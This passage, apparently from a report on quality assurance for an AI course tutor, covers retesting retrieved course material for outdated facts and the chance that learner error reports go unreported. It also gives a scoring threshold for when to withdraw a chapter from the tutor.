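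CourseChat's check on its prepared quizzes can't detect an outdated page. Each of the 435 questions is tied to its source excerpt and to a digital fingerprint of the original file. If somebody edits the file, the fingerprint changes and the question needs another look. This is a good safeguard against quizzes that no longer match the text, but it misses the outdated 3% because the file containing it hasn't changed.

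The answer key therefore needs scheduled checks too. When a fact changes, its question moves from the current set to the outdated set, and the tester reruns both. After the author adds a correction, the tester should repeat the affected question and ask neighbouring ones, in case the search returns the new passage in place of a sound definition. Rao, Keller and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. A reasonable minimum for a course on AI is a full retest before each term and a short one after each trigger.

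### Error reports that lead to a correction

Learners will report some errors that the tests missed, but not reliably. At the 15% reporting rate from Li's statistics study, an error that ten independent learners encounter still has about a 20% chance of going unreported. It takes 19 learners to bring that chance below 5%. On average, between five and six learners encounter the error without reporting it before someone does.

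Without a bonus for reports, the rate will probably be lower. At 3%, the chance that ten learners all stay silent is 74%.

A report also has to reach someone who can change the text. If half of the reports go only to a support desk that can't change it, as the Coursera learner's did, the effective rate falls from 15% to 7.5%, and the chance that ten encounters lead to no correction rises from 20% to 46%. Under the English standards, there should be a formal complaints mechanism through which users can escalate safety issues and get them resolved quickly. For errors of fact, the report button could automatically attach the question, answer, date and retrieved passages, then send them to a named person on the course team. CourseChat's developers propose a similar system, in which confirmed reports lead to corrections in the course material and become test cases for later versions, but they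 haven't yet tried it with students.

The course team should also tell the other learners, because otherwise only the learner who already doubted the answer will find out it was wrong. The team can use the log of retrieved passages to find everyone who received an answer from the faulty page, and the tutor can then send them the correction.

### When to withdraw a chapter

The normal response to an outdated statement is to correct or retire that passage. Withdrawing a whole chapter from the tutor costs learners its sound definitions, so the harm has to outweigh them. The scoring rule for abstention, with 1 point for a right answer, −c for a wrong one and b for a pointer to another source, gives a rough threshold. If a share o of the questions about the chapter meet uncorrected outdated passages, and the tutor gets those wrong and the rest right, its average score is (1 − o) − c · o. Keeping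 the chapter is better only if this exceeds b, or

o < (1 − b) / (1 + c).

With c = 3 and b = 0.2, the limit is 20%. If the tutor gets only 90% of the remaining questions right, the limit drops to about 11%. The share should come from the logs, because one outdated sentence that half the class asks about matters more than ten that nobody reads. No study found so far has tested such a rule, and the limit depends heavily on the chosen c.

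The team should remove a chapter at once, without a calculation, if the chapter gives advice that could expose a learner's password or run up a bill, or if nobody is responsible for keeping it up to date. The team should do the same if a retest shows that the tutor still gives the old answers after the author has added corrections, and keep the chapter out until they find out why.

Removing the passages from the search index isn't enough, because the tutor may then answer from the model's memory in the same confident tone. The tutor also needs an instruction to tell learners that the chapter is under revision and to give them the author's list of current sources. The chapter can return once the tutor has passed all four sets of questions against a newly dated answer key.
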